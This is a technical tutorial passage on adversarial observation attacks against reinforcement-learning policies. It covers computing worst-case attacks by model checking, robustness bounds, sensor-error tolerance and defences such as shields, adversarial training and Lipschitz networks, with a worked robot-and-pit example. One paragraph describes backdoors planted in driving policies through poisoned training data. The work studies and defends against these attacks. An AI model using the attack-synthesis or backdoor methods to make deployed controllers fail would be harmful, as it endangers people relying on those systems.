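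In other targeted attacks, the attacker chooses a policy instead of a property. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one that manipulates observations so that the agent follows the chosen policy. An attacker targeting a property could also use this method, by first computing a policy that makes the chosen failure likely and then trying to make the agent follow it through false observations. However, small changes to the observations may not be enough to force every action in that policy.

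### Temporal logic as a trigger

Temporal logic can also describe the situation that triggers an attack. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) studies backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants by tampering with the training data. The policy drives normally until it observes a particular traffic pattern, such as two cars overtaking it at the same time, and then makes a dangerous manoeuvre. A temporal-logic formula defines the traffic pattern but not the manoeuvre, which is fixed in advance. In a property impact attack, by contrast, the formula describes the failure.

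This kind of attack doesn't need false observations, because the other cars really are there. Ranking features by their sensitivity to small errors may therefore miss it. Checking the unattacked policy could reveal the backdoor, but only if the model includes other cars that can drive in the triggering pattern.

A brief search found no later observation attack that directly targets temporal-logic properties, although some may exist. The closest successor it found is the work by Bissey and colleagues.

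## How to find the worst possible attack and bound its damage

The damage from an attack that a tester finds is a lower bound on the damage an attacker can do. The property impact attack tries only one change per state, so a stronger attack may exist within the same limit on changes. For a small model, a model checker can compute the largest damage that any combination of allowed changes can cause.

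### The exact check

In 2022, Gross and colleagues proposed a check that uses the permissive policy introduced earlier, which includes every action that at least one allowed observation would trigger. In the resulting MDP, Pmax is the highest probability of failure under any allowed attack.

```
worst_case(MDP, policy, property, allowed):
    M       = empty MDP
    waiting = [initial state]
    while waiting is not empty:
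        s = take a state out of waiting
        if s is already in M: continue
        add s and its labels to M
        for each observation o in allowed(s), smallest change first:
            a = policy(o)
            if s already has action a in M: continue
            trigger[s, a] = o
            add action a to s, with its transitions from the MDP
            put every state that a can lead to in waiting
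    return Pmax of the property in M, the best action in each state, trigger
```

The model checker also returns the action to trigger in each state to achieve Pmax. Looking up each state's action in `trigger` gives the false observation to produce there, and the table of these observations is the worst attack. Because the loop tries small changes first, the table contains the smallest change that triggers each action. An easy way to test the software is to rebuild the Markov chain with the table in place, which should give Pmax again.

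The definition by Gross and colleagues excludes any action that isn't available in the true state. But a deployed system has to do something when the policy picks such an action, so the analyst should add the action the system would substitute. Otherwise, the bound may be too low.

A stochastic policy needs a different construction because it maps each observation to a probability distribution over actions. The analyst can give the attacker one choice per false observation and average the transition probabilities, weighting each action by the policy's probability of taking it under that observation. Including every action with a nonzero probability as a separate choice would usually give back the full MDP.

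### The robot and the pit under every possible attack

The robot from the earlier examples starts in cell 2, between the pit in cell 0 and the dock in cell 3. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and the robot goes left only if it observes a position of 3 or more. With ε = 1, the attacker has these options:

| True cell | Allowed observations | Actions they trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | right |
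| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | right, left |

The attacker can only change what happens in cell 2, by making the robot observe cell 3. The probability of reaching the pit then rises from 1/91 to 9/19, or about 0.474. The gradient attack found the same value, and the exact check proves that no attack within this bound does more damage.

An attacker who always shifts the observed position one cell lower leaves the probability at 1/91, because the robot still goes right in both cells. A tester who tried only this attack might call the policy robust.

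With ε = 2, the attacker can also make the robot observe cell 3 when it is in cell 1, so it goes left everywhere:

h₁ = 0.9 + 0.1 · h₂

h₂ = 0.9 · h₁

This gives h₂ = 0.81/0.91 = 81/91, or about 0.890, which equals the full MDP's Pmax given earlier. Increasing ε further therefore can't increase the damage. The analyst can also use the full MDP's Pmax as a quick first check. If it is below the limit in the requirement, the policy meets the requirement under every observation attack, and the analyst doesn't have to query the network.

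At ε = 2, the gradient attack always shifts the position by exactly two cells, so in cell 2 it produces the impossible observation 4. If a filter rejects this value and the robot uses its true position instead, the attack works only in cell 1, and the probability of reaching the pit is 1/11, or 0.091. The exact check also covers a shift of one cell, which passes the filter, so the worst-case probability is still 0.890.

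### What (ε, α)-robustness promises

A policy is (ε, α)-robust for a property if

|P* − P| ≤ α

where P is the property value without an attack. P* is Pmax if the attacker wants to raise the probability and Pmin if the attacker wants to lower it. To rule out a large change in either direction, the analyst has to check both.

For the robot with ε = 1, the difference is 9/19 − 1/91, or about 0.463, so its policy is (1, 0.47)-robust but not (1, 0.46)-robust. With ε = 2, the difference grows to 0.879.

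Passing the test with a small α doesn't mean that a policy is safe, because α limits the change in failure probability, not the failure probability. A policy that always fails passes with α = 0, since no attack can raise its failure probability. For a safety requirement, comparing Pmax directly with the maximum allowed failure probability is more useful. If the requirement allows the robot to reach the pit with probability at most 0.5, the robot meets it under every attack with ε = 1 but not under every attack with ε = 2.

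A robustness claim has to name the features the attacker can change, because Gross and colleagues define the set of attacks for one feature at a time. A proof should also use the upper bound from a two-sided solver.

### The worst attack compared with the attack found

The table compares the exact worst case with the property impact attack on the same feature. Each impact is a change in probability.

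| Behaviour | Feature | ε | Worst possible impact | Impact of the attack found | Time for exact check | Time for attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi drives forever with a passenger | done | 1 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 9 s | 20 s |
| Taxi drives forever without a passenger | done | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 s | 20 s |
| Taxi runs out of fuel with a passenger | fuel | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 25 s | 20 s |
| Taxi runs out of fuel without a passenger | y position | 2 | 1 | 1 | 27 s | 20 s |
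| Taxi runs out of fuel before finishing a job (two versions) | x position | 1 | 1 | 1 | 24 s, 30 s | 6 s |
| Collision within 100 steps | x position of an obstacle | 1 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 65 s | 213 s |
| Blackout within 100 steps | non-renewable production | 1 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 2 s | 2 s |
| Bankruptcy in the stock market | selling price | 1 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 15 s | 20 s |

The property impact attack fell short of the worst case for five of the nine properties. The gap matters most for the stock market, where a tester relying on the gradient would have estimated the risk of bankruptcy at 8%, although an attacker could raise it to 81%. The gradient only indicates how to weaken the policy's preference at the current step, so it can't be used to plan a sequence of errors that leads to bankruptcy.

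The zero in the second row is a proof that no attack that changes "done" by at most 1 can make the taxi drive forever without a passenger, however the attacker times the changes. Attacks on other features might still do so.

The 2023 conference version of the paper by Gross and colleagues gives the probabilities of a collision and a blackout without an attack as 0.1 and 0.2. These appear to be misprints, since the worst impacts fit probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02.

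For these two properties, the plain gradient attack on all features had a slightly larger impact (0.87 for collisions and 0.98 for blackouts) than the "worst possible" attack on a single feature. The worst case for a single feature therefore does not bound the damage from attacks on the whole observation.

The exact check was often faster than the attack, probably because the attack computes a gradient in every state. But the check produces an MDP, while the attack produces a Markov chain, so the check runs out of memory on smaller models than the attack does.

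### The cost of covering every attack

For one integer feature, the check queries the network up to 2ε + 1 times per state, or three times with ε = 1. If the attacker can change all n features, the maximum is (2ε + 1)ⁿ. The taxi has ten features, so ε = 1 allows 3¹⁰ = 59,049 observations per state. A model with 10,000 states would need 590 million queries, which would take almost two weeks at two milliseconds each.

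Different true states often share the same false observations, so storing the network's outputs avoids many queries to it. An analyst can also limit the attack to features that come from the same sensor. Testing all 45 pairs of the taxi's features takes at most 405 queries per state, but misses attacks that require changing three features at once.

Another option is to use the single-decision checks described earlier. For each state and action, a verifier checks whether any observation within ε makes the policy choose that action. The taxi has six actions, and the policy already chooses one of them without an attack, so this takes at most five checks per state instead of 59,049 queries. The verifier also covers fractional values, such as 2.5 jobs, and the analyst must include an action whenever the verifier returns "unknown". Both can make the computed Pmax too high, but never too low.

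Memory may be the bigger problem. The attacked model is never larger than the full MDP, but the full MDP can itself be too large to fit in memory, as it was for the 10 × 10 collision grid.

### Attackers that remember

Remembering earlier events helps neither an attacker nor a policy when the property is a plain "eventually" or "until" without a time limit, but it may help an attacker when the property has one temporal operator inside another.

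Suppose the attacker wants the robot to take a detour through cell 1 but still reach the dock, so that nobody notices a failure:

F ("cell 1" & F "dock")

If the attacker does nothing, the robot usually docks at once, and the behaviour the attacker wants has a probability of only 0.089. If the attacker always shows cell 3 when the robot is in cell 2, the robot visits cell 1 more but then often falls into the pit, and the probability is 0.426. An attacker with memory can interfere until the robot has visited cell 1 and then stop, which raises the probability to 0.9 × 81/91, or 0.801. Without memory, even an attacker who interferes at random can't get above about 0.52.

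A model checker finds the value 0.801 if it combines the MDP with an automaton that records whether the robot has visited cell 1. The attack table then needs two entries for cell 2, one for before the visit and one for after. The taxi's first deadlock property is also nested, so its worst impact of 0.44 may require an attacker with memory. For "collision within 100 steps", the best false observation can depend on how many steps remain.

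### The same attack measured by reward

Most research on worst-case observation attacks measures the damage in reward. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, defined the state-adversarial MDP for this purpose. It adds to an ordinary MDP a set B(s) of the observations that the attacker may produce in state s. For a fixed policy π, the lowest value that an attacker can force satisfies:

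V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · Σₛ′ Tr(s, a, s′) · (R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′))

Here R is the reward, and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. As in the exact check, the attacker solves an ordinary MDP whose actions are false observations.

If the robot's only reward is −1 for falling into the pit, the lowest value with ε = 1 and γ = 1 is −9/19, the negative of the worst pit probability. With γ = 0.9, the lowest value is −0.236 because later falls count for less, so it can't be compared with a limit on the probability of failure.

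Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, describe finding the optimal attack as NP-hard. This is consistent with the short computation times above, because solving the attacker's MDP takes polynomial time when the analyst can list all states and allowed observations. The difficulty comes from the number of possible observations, which grows exponentially with the number of features.

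For large problems, reinforcement learning can train an attacker, as in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021). Despite the paper's title, a trained attacker may not be optimal, so the damage it causes is only a lower bound on the worst-case damage.

Nie and colleagues also give an upper bound that doesn't require finding the attack. The loss in value is at most

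√2 · (1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) · Rmax · √D

where Rmax is the largest absolute reward and D is the largest difference that an attack can make to the policy's action probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This bound is often too loose to use. With γ = 0.99 and Rmax = 1, the factor in front of √D is about 14,000, but the total discounted reward always lies between −100 and 100, so no attack can cost more than 200. The bound is informative only if D is below about 0.0002. For a deterministic policy, D is infinite as soon as an attack changes a single action.

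A simpler guarantee uses the robust radius, the smallest change to an observation that changes the policy's decision. If the radius is larger than ε in every state the policy reaches, no attack of size ε or less has any effect, and the policy is (ε, 0)-robust for every property. According to Gross and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues could guarantee this for every frame while a policy played games such as Pong. The robot's radius is 2 in cell 1 but only 1 in cell 2, so it fails this test for ε = 1. The radius doesn't measure the damage from an attack, which depends on what happens after the decision changes.

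### Attacks on the environment's probabilities

An attacker can also interfere with the environment instead of the observations, for example by putting obstacles in a robot's way. Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems*, model this as a change to the transition probabilities. Each probability may change by at most ε, and the probabilities out of each state must still add to 1. The system is robust if no allowed change lowers the probability of a desired behaviour by more than a chosen amount.

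The result depends heavily on whether the attacker can create new transitions. Suppose the robot observes its true position and an attacker can change each transition probability by up to 0.1. If the attacker can only alter existing transitions, each move succeeds with probability 0.8, and the robot reaches the pit with probability 1/21, or 0.048. If the attacker can also create a direct transition from cell 2 to the pit with probability 0.1, the probability of reaching the pit rises to 3/23, or 0.130. An observation attack can't create such a transition, because it only influences which available action the policy takes.

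Oakley and colleagues search for the worst attack with an iterative optimizer. At each step, PRISM computes the property value for the current transition probabilities, and the optimizer then adjusts those probabilities. The alternative is to derive a formula for the property value in advance. On a grid of 25 states, the formula was faster when the attacker could change five transitions (0.13 seconds against 0.35) but much slower for ten (125 seconds against 2.4). With 225 states and 20 transitions, the PRISM method took 290 seconds and the formula method ran out of time.

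The experiments used a 5 × 5 grid in which an agent has to reach a goal within 200 steps. With ε = 0.3, an attacker who controlled 20% of the states and could add transitions lowered the probability of success from above 95% to nearly 0. An attacker who controlled 12% of the states and couldn't add transitions lowered it only to 85%. Because the attackers also controlled different shares of the states, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding transitions.

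The optimizer can also miss the worst attack. Oakley and colleagues point out that the problem is non-convex in general, so a search can stop at an attack that no small change makes more damaging, even if a very different attack would do more damage. The attacks it finds are genuine, but they don't prove that no worse attack exists. To prove a bound on the damage, an analyst can use their result that checking robustness reduces to checking a Markov chain with an interval for each transition probability.

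### How much sensor error a policy can tolerate

The checks so far fix the size of the attack and compute the damage. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes the acceptable damage and computes the largest sensor error that stays within it. The paper covers partially observable MDPs, in which the agent receives observations with known probabilities instead of seeing the state directly. The size of the error is the largest change to any of these probabilities, so a bound on it limits how often the sensor is wrong but not how far off its readings are.

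For example, suppose the robot's sensor sometimes shows cell 3 when the robot is in cell 2 and is otherwise accurate. If this happens with probability q, the robot moves from cell 2 to cell 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.8q. Bisection finds the largest q for which the robot reaches the pit with probability at most 0.02:

| q tried | Probability of reaching the pit | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.091 | try a smaller q |
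| 0.25 | 0.041 | try a smaller q |
| 0.125 | 0.024 | try a smaller q |
| 0.0625 | 0.017 | try a larger q |
| 0.09375 | 0.021 | try a smaller q |

The search converges to an error rate of about 8.7%. If the manufacturer specifies an error rate of 1%, the robot can tolerate an increase of about 7.7 percentage points. Bisection works because a larger allowed error can never improve the worst case.

Kraske and colleagues consider policies with a finite memory, for which it matters whether the error can depend on what the policy remembers. In their example, a rover measures the grain size and then the texture of the sand in a corridor. It can cross sand whose grains are large and smooth or small and angular, and otherwise it should take a longer route. If the grains are actually large and angular, the rover would get stuck. A false reading of "smooth" then sends it into the sand if it has correctly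 measured "large", but onto the longer route if it has wrongly measured "small". A worn sensor has the same error rate in both cases, while an attacker who knows the rover's earlier measurement can choose the more harmful reading each time.

When the error can depend on the policy's memory, the worst case can be computed in polynomial time. The method uses an interval Markov chain in which each step has two parts: the state changes, then the sensor produces a reading. Only the reading probabilities are intervals, because a faulty sensor can't change where the rover is. When the error must be the same regardless of memory, the computation can take exponential time. The error a policy tolerates when errors can depend on memory is never larger than the error it tolerates when they can't, so it is safe to use in both cases.

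The table shows the tolerable error on three standard benchmarks when the error may depend on the policy's memory. In Tiger, an agent listens at two doors to work out which hides a tiger. In RockSample, a rover decides which rocks are worth sampling, and in Baby, a carer decides when to feed a baby.

| Benchmark | For a 5% loss in value | For a 25% loss | For an 85% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.047 |
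| Baby | 0.027 | 0.141 | 0.498 |
| RockSample, 5 × 5 grid | 0.141 | 0.706 | any error |

The Tiger policy could lose 85% of its value if the sensor's probabilities were off by less than five percentage points. The RockSample policy never loses more than 35%, however large the error. The largest problem, an 8 × 8 version of RockSample, had 16,385 states, or about 1.5 million when combined with the policy's memory, and took 31 minutes.

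These results measure expected reward, which the method discounts when there is no time limit. To bound a failure probability, an analyst should therefore set a time limit and count each failure as a reward of −1. The method also assumes that readings with probability zero stay impossible. If the model describes a perfect sensor, the method allows no errors and reports that the policy tolerates any error up to the maximum of 1. Before using the method on a policy trained with perfect observations, the analyst has to give every plausible false reading a small probability.

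## How to repair or defend a policy and check it again

When a policy fails a check, the analyst should first find out whether any policy could pass it, since retraining can't improve on the best possible value, such as the robot's 1/91. If a better policy exists, the right change depends on the check's results.

| Result of the check | First change to try |
|---|---|
| Even the best possible policy violates the limit | Change the environment or the requirement |
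| The policy violates the limit, but a better policy exists | Retrain the policy or edit its weights |
| The policy violates the limit only under attack | Protect the sensor, or make the policy less sensitive to it |
| The policy makes a few bad decisions and retraining hasn't removed them | Block those actions while the policy runs |

Any change to the policy changes the induced Markov chain. Even one different action can lead to states that the old policy never reached, where nobody has checked the new policy's choices. A repair that prevents collisions may therefore make a taxi run out of fuel. The developer should keep a list of every property and attack to check, and repeat all the checks after each change.

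### Adversarial training

Adversarial training continues training a policy while an attack alters its observations. The policy chooses an action based on the altered observation, but the reward and the next state depend on the true state. Training therefore favours actions that work despite the attack.

Gross and colleagues tried this on the taxi policy. Their attack on the feature "done" had raised the probability that the taxi drives forever with a passenger on board from 0 to 0.19. After they trained the policy for 5,000 more episodes under this attack, the attack's impact fell to 0, but the impact of attacking any other feature rose to 1, the highest possible value.

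This shows that defending one feature can leave a policy more vulnerable through others, but one retrained policy is not enough to tell how often this happens. Gross and colleagues also did not compare it with a policy trained for 5,000 more episodes without attacks, so the extra training alone might have caused the side effect. The impact of 0 applies only to the gradient attack. Before retraining, the worst possible attack through "done" had an impact of 0.44, and they report no worst-case check of the new policy.

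The same figures could come from a failed repair, because the impact is an absolute difference. Suppose the retrained taxi always drove forever with its passenger, even without an attack. An attack on "done" that left this behaviour unchanged would have an impact of 0, and an attack on another feature that ended it would have an impact of 1. Ruling this out requires the retrained policy's property value without an attack.

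A developer can try to avoid the side effect by attacking a different feature in each episode and leaving some episodes unattacked. To find out whether this has worked, the developer has to run a new worst-case check for every feature.

### Retraining from counterexamples

König and colleagues retrain decision trees on their verifier's counterexamples. Their program follows each failure back through the recorded actions, by ten steps in the pole-balancing task CartPole, and starts half of the new training episodes there, because by the time the policy has failed it is too late to recover. The other half start normally so that the policy doesn't forget the rest of the task. In CartPole, the program keeps a new tree only if the verifier can prove it safe for at least as many steps as the old one.

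To find out how much the counterexamples contribute, König and colleagues also ran the same loop with normal starting states only.

| Result | Before | With counterexamples | Without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: average number of steps proved safe | 64 | at least 93 | at least 85 |
| CartPole: average score out of 500 | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Mountain car: runs that ended with a full proof | none | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
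| Mountain car: average score | 84 | 92 | 92 |

In CartPole, two rounds with counterexamples achieved as much as ten rounds without them. The benefit is less clear in the mountain car task, where a car has to climb out of a valley. In 11 matched pairs of runs, only the run with counterexamples succeeded, and in 4 pairs, only the run without them did. This difference could be due to chance. Most of the improvement in this task came from repeated training and verification.

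The safety proof for CartPole doesn't show the drop in score. König and colleagues think the score probably drops because the retraining episodes end at step 200, while the score covers 500 steps. The new trees may be safer early in a run and worse later, so the developer should check the later steps too.

### Editing the weights with feedback from a model checker

A developer can also change a network's weights directly. This is possible because ReLUs can express simple rules exactly. For an integer feature f, the expression

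max(0, f − c + 1) − max(0, f − c)

is 1 if f is at least c and 0 otherwise. If g₁ and g₂ are two such conditions, max(0, g₁ + g₂ − 1) is 1 only when both hold. A large weight from this unit to an action's score makes the network choose that action whenever both conditions hold.

In the weight-space study, Gross had two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, write all the weights of small policy networks. Each model received the PRISM code, the requirement and the size of the network. It could then revise its network in two stages:

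1. In dataset repair, the model received a list of states where its network didn't choose an optimal action.
2. In model-checking repair, it received the computed probability, a sample of states with the chosen actions, and one simulated run.

Each language model worked on the frozen lake, the taxi and the stock market three times, which gave 18 runs. All 18 networks achieved the best possible probability on the first attempt. These runs show that the models can write small policies, but they provide no evidence about repair.

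That evidence comes from six further runs with a stricter requirement. The taxi had to complete two jobs, and until then it could never carry a passenger with less than four units of fuel:

P>=1 [ !(passenger & fuel<4) U jobs_done=2 ]

In one run, DeepSeek's first network met this requirement. Dataset repair then raised the share of states with an optimal action from 37.9% to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell from 1 to 0. At most about 110 states still had a wrong action, but the taxi always reached at least one of them. One round of model-checking feedback restored the probability to 1. This was the only one of the 24 runs in which such feedback repaired a network.

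The program ranked the networks by accuracy before checking them against the requirement, so it discarded one that already met it. Checking the requirement after every edit would have prevented this.

The study is small, with models of at most 16,496 states and networks of at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Larger networks may be difficult, because 32 of DeepSeek's 67 answers already had the wrong shape, usually a few rows too many or too few. The benchmarks are also public, so the language models may have been trained on them. Gross suggests that the method could repair policies trained by reinforcement learning but didn't test this. For models this small, Storm can compute an optimal action for every state, so a developer who doesn't need a network could deploy a table of those actions.

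### Shields

A shield checks each action before the agent takes it and replaces unsafe ones. To compute a shield from an MDP, a model checker first finds the lowest possible probability of failure from every state, Pmin(s). The risk of taking action a in state s is then:

risk(s, a) = Σₛ′ Tr(s, a, s′) · Pmin(s′)

This is the probability of failure if the agent takes action a now and the safest actions afterwards. For the robot and the pit, the risks are:

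| True cell | Risk of going right | Risk of going left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.110 | 0.901 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.099 |

A shield with a limit of 0.05 blocks "left" in cell 2. In cell 1, both actions exceed the limit, so the shield has to allow the safer one, "right". The robot then always goes right and reaches the pit with probability 1/91.

With a limit of 0.1, the shield would allow "left" in cell 2, because the risk is 0.099. But a policy that goes left every time it is in cell 2 reaches the pit with probability 9/19, or about 0.474. The limit on each action doesn't limit the risk of the whole run, because each action's risk is calculated as if safe actions follow it, and the shield doesn't enforce them.

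The analyst can bound the risk of the whole run by treating the actions that the shield allows as a permissive policy and computing Pmax. This bound holds for every policy behind the shield, so the developer can retrain the network without repeating the calculation. Other properties, such as whether the robot reaches its goal, still need a new check, because a shield might prevent every collision by keeping the robot from ever getting there.

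Shields also take computing time. In the study by Corsi and colleagues, a shield eliminated all collisions in Particle World, a two-dimensional navigation task, but multiplied the computing time by 31 to 40. It replaced only 5% to 11% of the actions, so most of this time went into confirming actions that were already safe.

Their verification-guided shield is active only where the policy might be unsafe. Before deployment, the method:

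1. divides the inputs into boxes and uses samples to estimate which ones are safe;
2. tries to prove each apparently safe box safe, and moves any box with a counterexample to the unsafe set;
3. merges the unsafe boxes, about 60,000 per policy in Particle World, into fewer and larger ones.

Merging can add safe inputs to the unsafe set, which only activates the shield more often than necessary. The proofs took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy, but the developer needs to run them only once per network.

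| Task | Time the shield was active | Computing time with a full shield | With a verification-guided shield | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 29–45% | 31–40 times | 13–22 times | 41–65% |
| Mapless Navigation | 1–62% | 4.4–4.8 times | 1.5–3.6 times | 21–71% |

The computing times are relative to the same policy without a shield. In Mapless Navigation, where a robot steers using only its own sensors, Corsi and colleagues skipped the proofs to save time, so the guarantee for that task is only probabilistic. One of the policies there needed the shield for only 1.3% of decisions but took 1.6 times as long as without it, probably because the program has to test whether each input lies in an unsafe box.

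**Attacks on the shield's observations.** A shield can fail if it receives the same false observation as the policy. If an attack makes the robot observe cell 3 when it is in cell 2, the shield treats the robot as docked and does not block "left". The probability of reaching the pit is then 9/19, the same as without a shield. A separate, trustworthy position sensor for the shield would bring the probability back to 1/91.

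If a second sensor isn't available but the error is at most ε, the shield can allow only actions that are safe in every state within ε of the observation. With ε = 1, an observation of cell 3 could mean that the robot is in cell 2, so the shield blocks "left". It may also block useful actions, and sometimes no action is safe in every possible state.

A false observation can also keep a verification-guided shield switched off. To prevent this, the proof for each box has to show that the chosen action is safe in every true state within ε of the observation. This condition is stricter than the one in the ordinary proof, so the shield would be active more often.

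### Networks that react little to input changes

A developer can also build a Lipschitz bound into the network, for example so that no action's score can change by more than the largest change to any feature. An attack that changes each feature by at most ε can then lower the best action's score by at most ε and raise another's by at most ε, so the chosen action stays the same if its lead is greater than 2ε. If "right" scores 3.0 and "left" scores 2.5, no attack smaller than 0.25 can change the decision.

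The bound is useful only relative to the lead. Dividing every score by ten makes both the bound and the leads ten times smaller, so the policy is no more robust.

Nie and colleagues' method, SortRL, builds networks with this bound and trains them to copy an ordinary policy's actions, with each chosen action holding a large lead over the alternatives. They tested it on four Atari games. In RoadRunner, it scored 43,697 without an attack and 40,905 when a gradient attack changed each pixel by up to 5/255 of its range. Under the same attack, the best competing method scored 31,545 and an ordinary policy scored 0. SortRL lost little performance without attacks, though it scored slightly lower than an ordinary policy on two control tasks.

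A stronger attack may exist, but the proof shows that changes of up to 1/255 can't alter at least 99.69% of SortRL's actions in each game. The remaining actions could still cause a failure, but the proof makes a worst-case check easier because the analyst can keep the policy's usual action in every state where the lead exceeds 2ε, without querying the network for other observations.

Network design also affects how much performance a policy loses when it is made more robust. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) compared several designs on Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21. The bound γ limits how much the network's output can change relative to the change in its input, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

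| Network | Bound γ | Score without attack | Average attack size needed to beat the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalization | 10 | −19.4 | the policy already loses |
| Spectral normalization | 100 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| Sandwich layers | 5 | 17.5 | 183 |
| Sandwich layers | 10 | 19.5 | more than 200 |
| Sandwich layers | 100 | 20.2 | 43.3 |

Spectral normalization, a common method, limits the sensitivity of each layer separately. Multiplying these limits usually overestimates the sensitivity of the whole network, so the method makes the network less sensitive than the bound requires. Sandwich layers let some layers be more sensitive if others compensate. With γ = 10, the network with sandwich layers scored less than one point below the ordinary network and withstood attacks about ten times as large. These attack sizes also come from a gradient method,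 so smaller attacks may succeed.

A bound can also be too tight for the task. The best policy for swinging up a pendulum switches sharply between pushing left and pushing right. With γ = 4, the policy of Barbara and colleagues performed almost as well as an unbounded one, and it kept the pendulum upright under a 0.1-second delay that made the unbounded policy fail. Tightening the bound to γ = 3 hurt performance.

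*Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, by Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2022), explains why robustness shouldn't be the only goal. A policy that behaves the same way in every state is maximally robust, because false observations can't affect it. For the robot and the pit, such a policy is also the best one. Making the robot go right when it observes cell 3 removes every attack and doesn't change unattacked runs, since the robot never observes that cell in them. On the frozen lake, a policy that always goes up is also maximally robust, but it never reaches the frisbee.

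Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore set a maximum loss of reward, then look for the most robust policy within that limit. A developer with a safety requirement could similarly consider only policies that meet it when not under attack, then choose the one with the lowest Pmax under attack.

### Choosing the action with the best worst case

Some defences leave the network unchanged and use its outputs more cautiously. Everett describes a method that considers the worst outcome of each action when observations may be wrong. This approach, called CARRL, uses a network that estimates the value of each action, meaning the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. At each step, CARRL:

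1. takes all true states within ε of the observation;
2. uses bound propagation to find a lower bound on each action's estimated value over those states;
3. chooses the action with the highest lower bound.

Suppose the robot's only reward is −1 for falling into the pit, and its network estimates the values correctly. It observes cell 3 with ε = 1, so it may be in cell 2. The worst-case value is −0.099 for "left" and −0.011 for "right", so the robot goes right and the attack fails.

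CARRL guarantees that the network's estimate for the chosen action in the true state is at least the computed lower bound. Because that estimate may be wrong, and may also assume accurate observations in later steps, the guarantee does not bound the probability of failure. For a small model, the analyst can bound that probability by treating the whole CARRL procedure as the policy and running the worst-case check on it.

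The method needs extra computation for every decision, and it becomes more cautious as ε grows. If ε is so large that every observation is compatible with every state, the agent always chooses the same action, so false observations can't affect it, but it may be useless.

### Defences for several agents

In 2023, Gross, Schmidl, Jansen and Pérez extended model checking to teams of cooperating agents, including agents that use a denoiser, a program meant to remove an attacker's changes from their observations. In each state, the model checker can apply the attack and then the denoiser to every agent's observation, query the agents' policies and combine their actions. If these steps are all deterministic, the result is again a Markov chain.

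A check that attacks every agent at once can miss failures. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and each normally moves to its right. If an attack makes only one move left, they collide. If it makes both move left, they pass safely. A worst-case check therefore has to let the attacker choose which agents to deceive in each state. This can take a lot of computation, because an attacker who can trigger two actions for each of ten agents has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint actions to choose from.

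A denoiser can also alter a correct observation, which may cause failures that the original team didn't have. After adding a denoiser, the developer should therefore repeat the check without an attack.
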